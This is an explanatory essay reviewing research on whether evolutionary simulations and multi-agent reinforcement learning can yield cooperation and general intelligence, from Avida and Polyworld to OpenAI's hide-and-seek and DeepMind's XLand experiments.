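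Altruism did not increase when all helpers had the same marker regardless of how much they helped, because a program could display the marker, receive generous help and give very little. This is a milder form of the green-beard problem, since the cheat still helps a little. Altruism increased steadily only when a mutation that changed how much a program helped also changed its marker. The researchers supplied the means of helping and the methods of recognition, so these experiments test how programs evolve to use such tools, not whether the tools themselves can evolve.

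In *Task-switching Costs Promote the Evolution of Division of Labor and Shifts in Individuality* (2012), Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues made Avida programs lose time whenever they switched tasks, and let groups of programs compete. The more time switching took, the more division of labour the groups evolved. Some programs came to depend on the others and could no longer do alone what they did in the group. This resembles a small step towards a larger organism, but the researchers built selection between groups into the experiment.

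### Learning agents in social dilemmas

Agents can also learn to cooperate through reinforcement learning, which most multi-agent research uses instead of evolution. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) moved the prisoner's dilemma into simple video games. The main change, according to *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), is that cooperation and defection become ways of behaving over time rather than single moves.

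In one of the 2017 games, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other. Each received a reward only for its own apples. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce, and agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive. In a hunting game that gave a larger reward for catching prey together, larger networks led to more cooperation. Larger networks made agents better at whatever the game rewarded, so more intelligent agents may not be more cooperative.

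Researchers then developed several remedies, which usually changed the reward:

- **Inequity aversion:** Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) reduced an agent's reward when it earned more or less than the others. An agent that exploits its neighbours then loses some of the benefit, and one that falls behind has a reason to punish them.
- **Social influence:** Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) gave an agent extra reward for affecting what others did. They measured this by comparing the others' likely actions with what they would probably have done if the agent had acted differently.
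- **Evolved rewards:** Wang and colleagues (2019) let evolution shape an internal reward while reinforcement learning shaped each agent's behaviour.

The first two remedies give agents a social motive that would otherwise have had to evolve. The third is closest to the survival argument because the motive does have to evolve. But this remedy worked only when the researchers also set up selection to favour cooperation, for example by matching cooperative agents with each other. Agents were also still selected to reproduce based on a fitness score.

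### Agents that adapt to their partners

Other researchers kept the rewards unchanged and altered how agents respond to one another. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results, describes a 2018 method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) as an important early example. Ordinary learners kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA agents considered how their moves would affect what their opponents learned, and they surprised the researchers by arriving at tit-for-tat. But the method gave each agent an explicit model of how its opponent learned.

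Morri and colleagues do not give their agent its partner's rewards. The agent predicts how the partner will respond, then uses its own estimate of future reward to value the same situation from the partner's side. It adds this second value to its own when choosing an action. An agent that always did this was easy to exploit. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it averaged 0.7 points against a standard learner's 3.7. The researchers therefore let the agent switch temporarily to a hostile policy when its partner behaved worse than expected. With this change, the agent and a standard learner together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round, compared with 2 for a pair of standard learners.

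Switching was less useful in a game where agents had to clean a river before apples would grow. A standard learner paired with the switching agent had an average combined score of 16. The average was 18 when its partner always used the cooperative policy and 14 when its partner was another standard learner. The scores varied too much over five runs to be sure of the ranking. Morri and colleagues stress that they don't modify the rewards, but they do modify the values the agent acts on, so concern for the partner is still built in.

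Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to act as a learning rule, adjusting an agent's strategy after every match. At first, the agent and an ordinary learner each cooperated in about half the rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The way the agent's strategy changed from match to match had therefore trained the learner to cooperate while being exploited.

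Two agents using the discovered rule cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. But 40% of the training matches had been between copies, and the researchers credited both copies with the pair's average payoff. This removed the dilemma from those matches, because with the usual payoffs each copy got 3 if both cooperated, but only 2.5 if one exploited the other. The agents were therefore directly rewarded for cooperating with copies, though they still had to respond differently to copies and ordinary learners without being told which they were facing.

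Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that learned to cooperate with each other without this kind of credit. The agents were neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round match, so they could adapt to a partner during the match without changing their weights. Each agent played half its training matches against another learner and half against simple players, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents received only their own payoffs and no information about who they were playing.

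The researchers trained agents in stages to find out why:

1. An agent that trained only against the simple players learned to work out how its partner was playing and adapt during the match.
2. A new agent that trained against this first one learned to extort it, using its tendency to adapt to push it into unfair cooperation.
3. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

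Mutual extortion produced cooperation because each agent was responsive enough for the other to influence. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple players, the agents had little reason to become responsive, and they learned to defect. They also learned to defect when the researchers told them who their partners were, because they no longer had to infer this from their partners' behaviour. Cooperation therefore depended on the mixture of training partners, which the researchers had chosen.

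*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) also reports that learning agents cooperated less when they could identify their partners. A defector that can recognise a particular victim only has to learn how to exploit that victim, while a cooperator has to learn how to protect itself from several agents. Without identities, defectors couldn't tell which agents would keep cooperating and which would retaliate, so exploitation was riskier. Agents relied less on identity when they could see five or ten of their opponents' past moves instead of one.

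Information about past behaviour can increase cooperation. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents decided whether to give up some of their own reward to help one another, and judged each other using direct experience and gossip. Removing either source reduced cooperation. The agents learned how to use reputation without having to invent it, because the researchers had built a separate component for each source.

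## What does a larger or more realistic world add?

Each program in the soups occupied a few dozen bytes of memory and interacted with one other program at a time. Premise 2, that a computer can simulate enough of the process that produced human intelligence, may require a much richer world. Researchers can enrich a world by making it larger, making its physics more detailed, or giving agents room to invent things that nobody specified in advance. A world can have one of these features without the others. For example, a chessboard with a million squares is large but not realistic, and a perfect simulation of a puddle would leave agents little to invent.

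### A beach with no way home

The best evidence about size comes from Bejjani and colleagues, whose simulation held more than 60,000 agents on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Agents need water, energy and biomass. Water flows downhill to the sea, energy grows slowly on biomass that no agent is carrying, and total biomass never changes. Every action uses some water and energy. To reproduce, an agent must gather enough extra biomass to supply its offspring. When an agent dies, everything it was carrying drops onto its cell.

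A neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights chooses among nine actions: resting, three kinds of movement, attacking, eating each of the three resources, and reproducing. The network has no memory, receives no reward, and cannot learn. Its weights change only at birth, when the program adds a little random noise to the parent's weights.

In one set of runs, the world was a beach beside an ocean. Agents that could sense only their own cell did well in the water at first, but some wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died there. Each death moved biomass from the sea to the beach. In one typical run on a 256 by 256 grid, almost all the biomass was on land after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died at about step 185,000.

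Agents with a compass, which tells them which of four directions they are facing, often escaped this fate. In a similar run some of them began walking inland at around 150,000 steps, eating what their ancestors had left there and returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by 200,000 steps, and the population survived to the end of the run at two million. The researchers call this mining, and they count it as having evolved once the free biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. They ran each combination of world size and compass four times:

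| Grid | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass | Average fall in land biomass, with compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14% |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20% |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 45% |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 58% |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 82% |

The last column covers only the runs in which mining evolved. It suggests that agents in the larger worlds did not make much longer trips. If agents walked about the same distance inland whatever the size of the world, they would clear a smaller share of a deeper beach, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

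A large world made mining evolve more reliably but was not necessary, since mining also evolved in two of the smallest worlds. In a further 192 runs, enlarging the grid from 128 by 128 to 512 by 512 raised the rate at which populations evolved mining about sixfold, while having a compass raised it about 35-fold. Both changes greatly reduced extinction.

The shape of the land mattered too. On a 512 by 512 grid, agents with a compass mined in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suspect this is because walking straight east or west always leads back to water on an island or isthmus, while no such simple rule works around a lake. If they are right, these agents evolved a rule of thumb that suited the map rather than an ability to navigate.

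### More space or more attempts?

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves like many small ones running side by side. They divided the same total area and the same number of starting agents into four worlds of 512 by 512, sixteen of 256 by 256, or sixty-four of 128 by 128. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. The researchers conclude that the dynamics of a large world differ from the average of many small ones.

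Although this rules out averaging, the large worlds may still have succeeded mainly because they got more attempts and kept the results. A 512 by 512 world has the area of sixteen 128 by 128 worlds. If each of those sixteen areas independently had a one in four chance of producing mining, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.75^16, or 99%. In a connected world, the discovery can then spread to the other areas, and survivors from one area can resettle another where everyone has died.

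The sixfold increase in the rate of mining fits this explanation. The area was sixteen times larger, so there is no sign that agents discovered mining more easily per cell. The comparison is slightly biased against the large worlds, though, because clearing 10% of a bigger beach takes longer.

The researchers also varied the number of agents at the start, which made little difference on a 256 by 256 grid because populations that began with 128 to 8,192 agents soon converged on a similar size. Adding resources, which let the world support more agents, made mining more reliable. Mutation could not be too weak or too strong, but mining evolved in at least three of four runs across a more than tenfold range of mutation strengths.

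The most encouraging result for the survival argument is that a larger world can make up for a poor choice of network by the designers. On the 256 by 256 grid, all the populations with the smallest network died out, as did half of those with the largest. On the 512 by 512 grid, populations with either network consistently evolved mining. This gives some support to premise 5.

### Seeing and killing

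In an ocean world with no land, some agents could see a 7 by 7 square around themselves, while blind agents had only a compass and could sense only their own cell. On a 512 by 512 grid, sighted agents spent 26% of their actions moving and 53% eating, compared with 42% and 40% for blind agents. Populations of sighted agents were more than twice as large. Seeing a 3 by 3 square was much less useful, and a 9 by 9 square was no better than 7 by 7.

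The advantage of sight grew with the size of the world. Sighted populations were about 1.3 times as large as blind ones on the 128 by 128 grid and 2.8 times as large on the 1,024 by 1,024 grid. But dividing the populations by the area gives a different picture:

| Grid | Sighted agents per 100 cells | Blind agents per 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| 256 × 256 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| 512 × 512 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
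| 1,024 × 1,024 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

The gap between sighted and blind agents widened in larger worlds. Sighted agents did no better, but blind agents did worse, perhaps because they tended to gather in corners, which make up a smaller part of a large map.

Agents could also attack, which killed everyone in the 3 by 3 square in front of them and left the victims' resources on the ground for anyone to eat. Sighted agents on the 512 by 512 grid attacked in only 1.5% of their actions but averaged 0.75 kills per attack, while blind agents attacked in 4.5% of their actions and averaged 0.38 kills. Bejjani and colleagues interpret this as specialised predation. When they halved attack damage, agents attacked less often and their populations grew.

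### No sign of cooperation

Bejjani and colleagues did not measure cooperation and do not report any. Reciprocity was impossible, since the agents had no memory.

Cooperation could also have evolved among relatives. They often start out close together, and each agent inherits a colour that sighted agents can see, so selection might favour agents that avoid attacking others of their own colour. But colour mutates separately from behaviour, so an aggressive mutant could keep the colour of its peaceful relatives, much like the cheats with false markers in the Avida experiments on altruism. The researchers could check whether agents attack their own colour less often than chance would predict.

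### Polyworld and "good enough" brains

A larger world gives selection more to act on, but it may not reward larger or more complex brains. Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, a much smaller simulation from the 1990s, allows a direct test of this. Its agents see a row of pixels and can move, eat, fight and mate. Genes determine how many neurons an agent has and how they connect. Hebbian learning then strengthens or weakens those connections during the agent's life, according to the neurons' activity. The agents described in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) had roughly 50 to 200 neurons.

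Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, asked whether selection makes these networks more complex. They measured complexity as

*C*(*X*) = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*x*ᵢ | *X* − *x*ᵢ)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the whole network, which measures how varied its activity is. Each term in the sum is the uncertainty left about one neuron when the activity of all the others is known. Suppose a network has three neurons that are each on half the time. If they are independent, *H*(*X*) is 3 bits and the sum is also 3, so *C* is 0. If they always do the same thing, *C* is 1 − 0 = 1. If two are independent and the third is on only when exactly one of those two is on, any two neurons determine the third, and *C* is 2 − 0 = 2. *C* is therefore high when neurons do different things but still affect each other.

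Complexity can rise without selection. If a population starts out very simple, random change will mostly make it more complex. To separate the effect of selection from that of random change, the researchers ran ten simulations normally and recorded every birth and death. They then repeated each one with births and deaths at the same times, but chose at random which individuals reproduced and which died. This removed selection while keeping the amount of reproduction the same.

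For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. Complexity with selection then levelled off, and by step 7,000 the populations without selection had caught up. From about step 8,000 until the runs ended at step 30,000, after about 400 generations, the populations without selection were significantly more complex than those with it. In seven of the ten runs with selection, complexity stayed near the same modest level, and in three it rose again late in the run. Yaeger and colleagues think that selection had produced a "good enough" solution and then removed most changes to it.

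Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, compared this timing with the agents' behaviour. The world had two patches of food, one with 80% of the supply and one with 20%. By about step 4,000 the agents had mostly settled in the patches in roughly those proportions, and this changed little after step 7,000. Complexity stopped rising at about the time the agents had solved the main problem they faced. The energy needs of larger brains can't explain the plateau, because Yaeger had set up these runs so that extra neurons and connections used no extra energy.

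He also tried rewarding complexity directly. Complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other runs, but the agents didn't look for food, and most of them turned in tight circles for much of the run. So complex activity doesn't imply useful ability, let alone general intelligence.

Yaeger and colleagues expected that richer environments with more niches would produce more complex brains, but had not tested this. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argues that evolutionary growth in complexity is best understood as a passive trend. On that view, a larger and longer simulation might contain a few very complex lineages because it contains more lineages, even without a general pressure towards intelligence.

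### Programmable machines

Agents in Bejjani and colleagues' world could not invent a boat, because none of their nine actions could make one. Lu and colleagues' JaxLife leaves more room for invention because its agents can make land more or less fertile and program robots by sending them messages. The robots use no energy and act several times for each action an agent takes.

The researchers proved that these robots are Turing-complete, meaning that enough of them in the right arrangement could carry out any computation. They did so by manually arranging robots to reproduce Rule 110, a simple pattern-generating rule already known to be Turing-complete. They also programmed robots to patrol, carry agents and fertilise land. Because people designed these examples, they show what is possible in the world but provide little evidence of what evolution will find there.

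The behaviour that evolved was simpler. In runs with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed diagonal stripes of productive land and travelled along them. Robots moved along the same stripes and helped make them fertile. The stripes later broke down and energy use fell. The robots helped produce food, but the agents may have had a very limited ability to program them.

Agents also became more sensitive to messages over time. Lu and colleagues measured this by calculating how much a small change in a message would alter an agent's action. A high value means messages affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that they carry useful information. With 256 agents, however, the value stayed close to zero, possibly because so many agents were sending messages that it was better to ignore them.

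When JaxLife's population was increased from 32 to 256 agents, large patterns appeared only with more agents. Energy use per agent stayed roughly level up to 128 agents, but at 256, energy use repeatedly rose and crashed as the agents exhausted their main source of food. The researchers warn that results vary wildly with the starting conditions, and they leave altruism for future work. JaxLife gives its agents far more room to invent than Polyworld does, but nobody has yet shown that they use much of it.

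### Surviving in Atari games

Schmidgall turned existing games and robot simulations into tests of survival. Each organism is a small neural network that occupies one cell in a row. At every step, it has some chance of copying itself, with mutations, into an empty neighbouring cell, so an organism that lives longer tends to leave more copies. The copying mechanism and the definition of death are both built in.

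In the simplest task, an organism dies if it lets a pole fall off a cart. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. Soon after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the row. Evolution then stopped, because no organisms died and there were no empty cells to copy into.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the organisms found good ways to survive that had little to do with playing well. In Pong, losing a point meant death, and they found a place to leave the paddle where the computer opponent would return the ball to the same spot forever. In Space Invaders, where clearing the screen ends the game, they destroyed every alien except one and spent the rest of their lives dodging it.

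Schmidgall got more useful behaviour by making organisms perform tasks to get energy. A simulated cheetah had to move forward to stay alive, and a Pong player had to keep scoring. In the tank game BattleZone, organisms that had to destroy enemies for energy reached a median score of 102,000 after about a day on a single processor core. That score was comparable with many of the best results published at the time. But giving an organism energy for each destroyed tank is very close to giving it a reward, so the designer still chose the goal, even though the way of playing evolved through selection.

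### Why selection finds the bugs

The trick in Pong is an example of a general problem with simulated worlds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many cases in which evolution exploited errors that the researchers didn't know about. If a flaw in the program gives a creature more speed or energy, the creature's descendants spread, just as they would if the advantage came from the simulation's intended physics.

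One case involved simulated swimmers. A computer calculates motion in small jumps of time, and the simplest way to do this, Euler's method, assumes that speed and force stay constant during each jump. For a part that swings back and forth, with a frequency of ω radians per second and jumps of Δt seconds, the method multiplies the part's energy at every jump by

1 + (ωΔt)²

For slow movements, the error is tiny. If ωΔt is 0.001, energy grows by only 0.01% over 100 jumps. If it is 0.1, energy grows by 1% with each jump and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100. The swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which let them gain energy from the error and swim unrealistically fast.

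In another case, the simulator saved computing time by using larger time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny creatures that sank into the ground between steps and moved by using the force of the simulator pushing them back out.

Greater physical detail would remove some of these errors, but a more complicated simulator has more code that can contain others. The easier an exploit is, the more it weakens the survival argument. If agents can get free energy from any small movement, they can thrive without solving the problems that were supposed to make them intelligent. What they learn about the bug will also be useless outside the simulation.

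### Why most worlds settle down

Even a world without bugs may stop producing anything new. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex forms. It is difficult to measure because, as *TerraLingua* (2026) points out, most definitions require researchers to decide in advance which kinds of novelty to count. Lu and colleagues mention Geb, an earlier simulation said to be the first to pass a standard statistical test for open-endedness. They describe Geb as relatively simple, so passing such a test evidently doesn't require much intelligence.

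Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions in 2014, and built a simulated world called Chromaria to investigate them:

1. An individual must do something non-trivial before it can reproduce.
2. New kinds of individual must create new ways of meeting that requirement.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where to go and what to interact with.
4. There must be no fixed limit on how large or complex individuals can become.

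In Chromaria, a creature can reproduce only after finding a place that matches its colours. It then becomes part of the landscape, where its colours may provide a place for a different creature.

Bejjani and colleagues' world meets the first and third conditions. It partly meets the second, because the deposits that agents mined existed only because earlier agents had died on the beach. It fails the fourth, because every network in a run has the same fixed size. Polyworld also limits the size of its networks, but complexity plateaued far below what those networks could reach, so the limit can't explain the plateau. Polyworld's failure to meet the second condition seems to be the bigger problem, because once agents had settled in the food patches, they faced few new problems.

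Rivals can supply new problems, as premise 3 requires. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) evolved robot controllers to compete in duels, using a method that starts with small networks and lets them grow. The average number of connections tripled over 500 generations, with sudden rises followed by periods of adjustment. When the researchers assigned fitness at random, some networks grew even larger, so the method was not adding structure only because it could. The experiment had both competition and room to grow, but the designers also provided a fitness score and a contest in which extra complexity was useful.

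*On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) argues that complexity can grow without limit only if something keeps its disadvantages in check or makes simplification fatal. One disadvantage is that a more complex organism has more genes that mutation can damage. If each essential gene has a 0.1% chance of being damaged in copying, an organism with 100 essential genes passes on an undamaged set 90% of the time. With 1,000 genes the figure is 37%, and with 5,000 it is under 1%. More and more of the effect of selection is then to preserve what has already evolved. The paper suggests that changing the scale of mutation with the organism's complexity is one way around this.

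A different kind of genome may also help. An animal's genes don't specify each cell separately, and a single change can alter many parts of the body together. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that genomes that work this way can start a growth in complexity that selection by survival constraints alone could not. If this holds up, a larger world would still need a suitable form of inheritance, which designers currently have to provide.

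### Worlds learned from recordings

Designers could avoid writing a world's rules by training a neural network, called a world model, to predict what happens next. The model generates the next scene from the current scene and an action, so an agent can practise inside it. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates explorable worlds from a written description. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, an agent learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising in a world model instead of the game.

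Worlds generated by models such as Genie 3 can look far more realistic than a grid of coloured cells, but they are poorly suited to a long survival competition. Evolution needs many agents and a world where changes to resources persist from one generation to the next. When DeepMind announced Genie 3, it said that a world stayed usable for a few minutes and that interactions between several independent agents were still a research problem.

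Agents can also exploit errors in learned worlds. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of a shooting game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in this version from ever firing.

These world models also have human data built into them. The Minecraft model learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, which included situations that people reached because they already knew how to mine and build. An agent that evolved in such a world might get its tools, and perhaps its habits of cooperation, from the people in the recordings. A world model trained only on recordings of weather or falling rocks would be less of a shortcut.

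### Does realism lead to intelligence?

None of these experiments shows that a more realistic world produces more intelligent agents. Bejjani and colleagues found that larger scale and better senses made simple behaviours more reliable, and they believe rich environments may provide a natural path to increasingly intelligent agents. But they didn't vary physical detail on its own. In Polyworld the environment stayed the same and complexity levelled off. Lu and colleagues changed the number of agents but didn't test what happened without the robots.

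Aaron Walsman, who led the work with Bejjani, told the Kempner Institute that nobody yet knows whether something like an octopus would need an enormous world or could evolve in a small, well-designed one. His team is now spreading its simulations across several processors to make the worlds larger.

A larger world won't settle the question by itself, because agents can adapt very well to it and still be helpless anywhere else. A better test would evolve populations in worlds that differ in only one respect, such as the detail of the physics, and then move them all to an unfamiliar world. Bejjani and colleagues could try a simple version with their existing maps by taking agents from the island, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, and placing them beside the lake, where that strategy can fail.

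## Does competition produce general intelligence or only skill at one game?

Moving evolved agents from an island to a lake would show whether they had learned skills that work beyond one map. Reinforcement learning researchers have run many such tests, some on agents trained through competition. The results bear on the most demanding part of premise 3, the claim that competition rewards ever broader ability.

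### Intelligence for dealing with others

Sutskever's theory about the tribe is a version of an older idea, the social intelligence hypothesis. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates needed their intelligence mainly for dealing with one another. A rival can learn to see through a trick, but a nut doesn't become harder to crack because an ape has learned to crack it. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that stresses rank, in which the competition continues until anatomy stops the brain from growing larger.

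In the 1990s, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. But in 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that, after accounting for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size and group size did not.

In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled how large a brain would justify the energy it uses. Their model produced human-sized brains and bodies when about 60% of the challenges were ecological ones that individuals faced alone, 30% required cooperation and 10% involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which Sutskever's theory relies on, seemed unimportant. All these studies use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, so they don't settle the question, but the tribe theory isn't established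 either.

### The autocurriculum argument

Leibo and his colleagues at DeepMind based a proposal for AI research on the idea that rivals give each other problems to solve. They start with a version of Go in which a single player tries to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who knows that has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent turns this puzzle into a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

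When an opponent changes strategy, an agent has to find a better strategy of its own and learn the sequence of small actions that carries it out. Its old behaviour no longer works, so it has to explore, and designers don't need to add a reward for curiosity.

Cooperation can create problems too. Punishment, for example, replaces the original dilemma with a new one over who will do the punishing. Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving one social dilemma always creates another, but they say this idea still needs to be stated formally and tested in experiments.

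They also attach conditions to the argument. The game has to be large, because in a game with few strategies the players soon reach an equilibrium and stop adapting. The sequence of problems must not repeat. And something has to preserve earlier discoveries so that later ones can build on them.

Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will provide enough variety, and answer "Perhaps not". Their argument up to that point isn't specific to humans, so it would also predict great intelligence in many other social animals. They attribute the difference between humans and these animals to culture. People copy useful inventions, which lets populations grow. A larger population competes harder for resources and is less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies.

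If they are right, a simulated world needs agents that learn from each other across generations, which Bejjani and colleagues' memoryless agents could not do.

### Going in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows how an agent can keep beating its predecessor without getting any better. Suppose an agent always plays rock, and each new version learns to beat only the version before it:

| Version | Move | Against the previous version | Against version 1 |
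|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | Wins |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Draws |

Each version wins all its games against the previous one, yet version 4 is identical to version 1. A researcher who measured only those wins would wrongly conclude that the versions keep improving.

The usual way to prevent this cycling is to train against a mixture of earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version plays the best reply to the record of all past moves, the record approaches one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors. A player who copies these proportions breaks even on average against any opponent, so there is nothing left to learn.

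Go is big enough to postpone that point for a very long time, although Leibo and colleagues mention a study that found similar loops among versions of AlphaGo and another Go program. Forgetting isn't always harmful in such a game. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rediscovered some standard human sequences of moves and later dropped some for other variations. But it still learned only Go, so an autocurriculum can be very long without teaching a broad range of skills.

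### Hide-and-seek

The best-known attempt to get broader skills from competition is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place so the other team couldn't shift it.

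At each step, every hider received 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each episode to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. Nobody received points for using objects, but the teams went through six strategies:

| New strategy | Team | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
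| Building a shelter from boxes and locking it | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into the shelter with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the area beforehand | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

These figures are approximate. In the researchers' timing test, the standard set-up needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth strategy.

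This is good evidence that rivals can set each other new problems in a world with physical objects. It also shows that those problems depend heavily on the world's physics and starting layouts. Seekers could ride boxes only because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers made the starting layouts less varied. Baker and colleagues accept that this world allows a limited range of strategies and would probably not produce a seventh one.

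The agents learned to work as a team, for example by each bringing a box to the building site. Every member received the team's score, so they had no incentive to defect.

Baker and colleagues then gave the agents five new tasks, using the same actions, senses and kinds of object. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with beginners and with agents that had previously received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations:

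| Task | Result for agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting place | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Discover the order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring |
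| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as beginners, but slightly slower to learn |

Most surprisingly, agents that had spent many millions of episodes building shelters had no advantage over beginners when they had to build one for another purpose. When agents from different stages of training were tested, scores on tasks that needed navigation and memory improved with training, but scores on the building tasks were unrelated to how far the agents had progressed through the six strategies.

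The researchers think the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be reused in further training. Most tasks had only three runs, so the slight differences could easily change in a larger test. A large general advantage would probably have shown up even with so few runs.

Adding agents doesn't by itself broaden what they learn. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* reports that large teams competing for resources in the game Lux progressed from basic skills to group strategies. But these were strategies for Lux, and a central network controlled the agents.

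### Many games instead of one

DeepMind's XLand experiment varied the game itself. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that generates three-dimensional landscapes and games for up to three players. The system makes goals by combining simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a black pyramid. The players' goals may conflict, coincide or be unrelated. Each agent sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its own goal, but not of the other players' goals.

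Agents also trained against players from previous generations. After five generations, the final agent scored in every held-out test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never played.

Scoring in a task is a low standard, because the agent only has to satisfy its goal for one of the game's 900 steps. A more informative figure is its average on the tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, where it satisfied its goal for 585 steps. The best possible average is unknown but can't exceed 900, so the agent achieved at least 65% of it.

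In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a high floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to disturb things when it was stuck. The second habit is useful in many games, but it requires much less than an understanding of ramps.

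The agent also seems to have kept improving instead of cycling through the same strategies. The researchers had 13 saved versions from the last generation play hide-and-seek against each other in every combination. Later versions were generally better as both hiders and seekers, although the versions had never trained against one another.

### How much rested on the choice of tasks?

Random tasks from XLand were mostly too hard or too easy to learn from, so Stooke and colleagues added a filter. It tried each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. The agent trained on the task only if three conditions held:

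1. The agent rarely did very well, so it still had something to learn.
2. The agent usually beat the random player, so its actions made a difference.
3. The random player did badly, so the task wasn't trivial.

In one comparison, removing this filter lowered the agent's scores on its weaker tasks by about 65%. Early in training, removing both the filter and a reward for exploring left the agent unable to learn anything meaningful.

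As the agent improved, the filter selected more competitive games and stronger opponents, although nobody had designed it to favor them. This supports premise 3 because it suggests that rivals are a good source of problems of the right difficulty. But designers had to write the system that generated the games and the test used to select them.

A second DeepMind experiment is harder to explain as a result of competition. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues added hidden rules to XLand. For example, putting a yellow sphere next to a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent could try each task several times. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory, so it could experiment in early attempts and use what it had learned in later ones.

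The weights of the agent's neural network didn't change at test time, so any improvement had to come from its memory. This makes its ability to improve closer to general intelligence than to skill at a fixed game. Extra attempts improved its results on more than 80% of unfamiliar tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, although the people complained of a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores.

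This agent, called AdA, trained alone. Another version trained on a mix of solo tasks and tasks with a partner that shared its goal. Both became adaptable without conflicting goals, so competition isn't the only way to produce this kind of generality and may not be the best.

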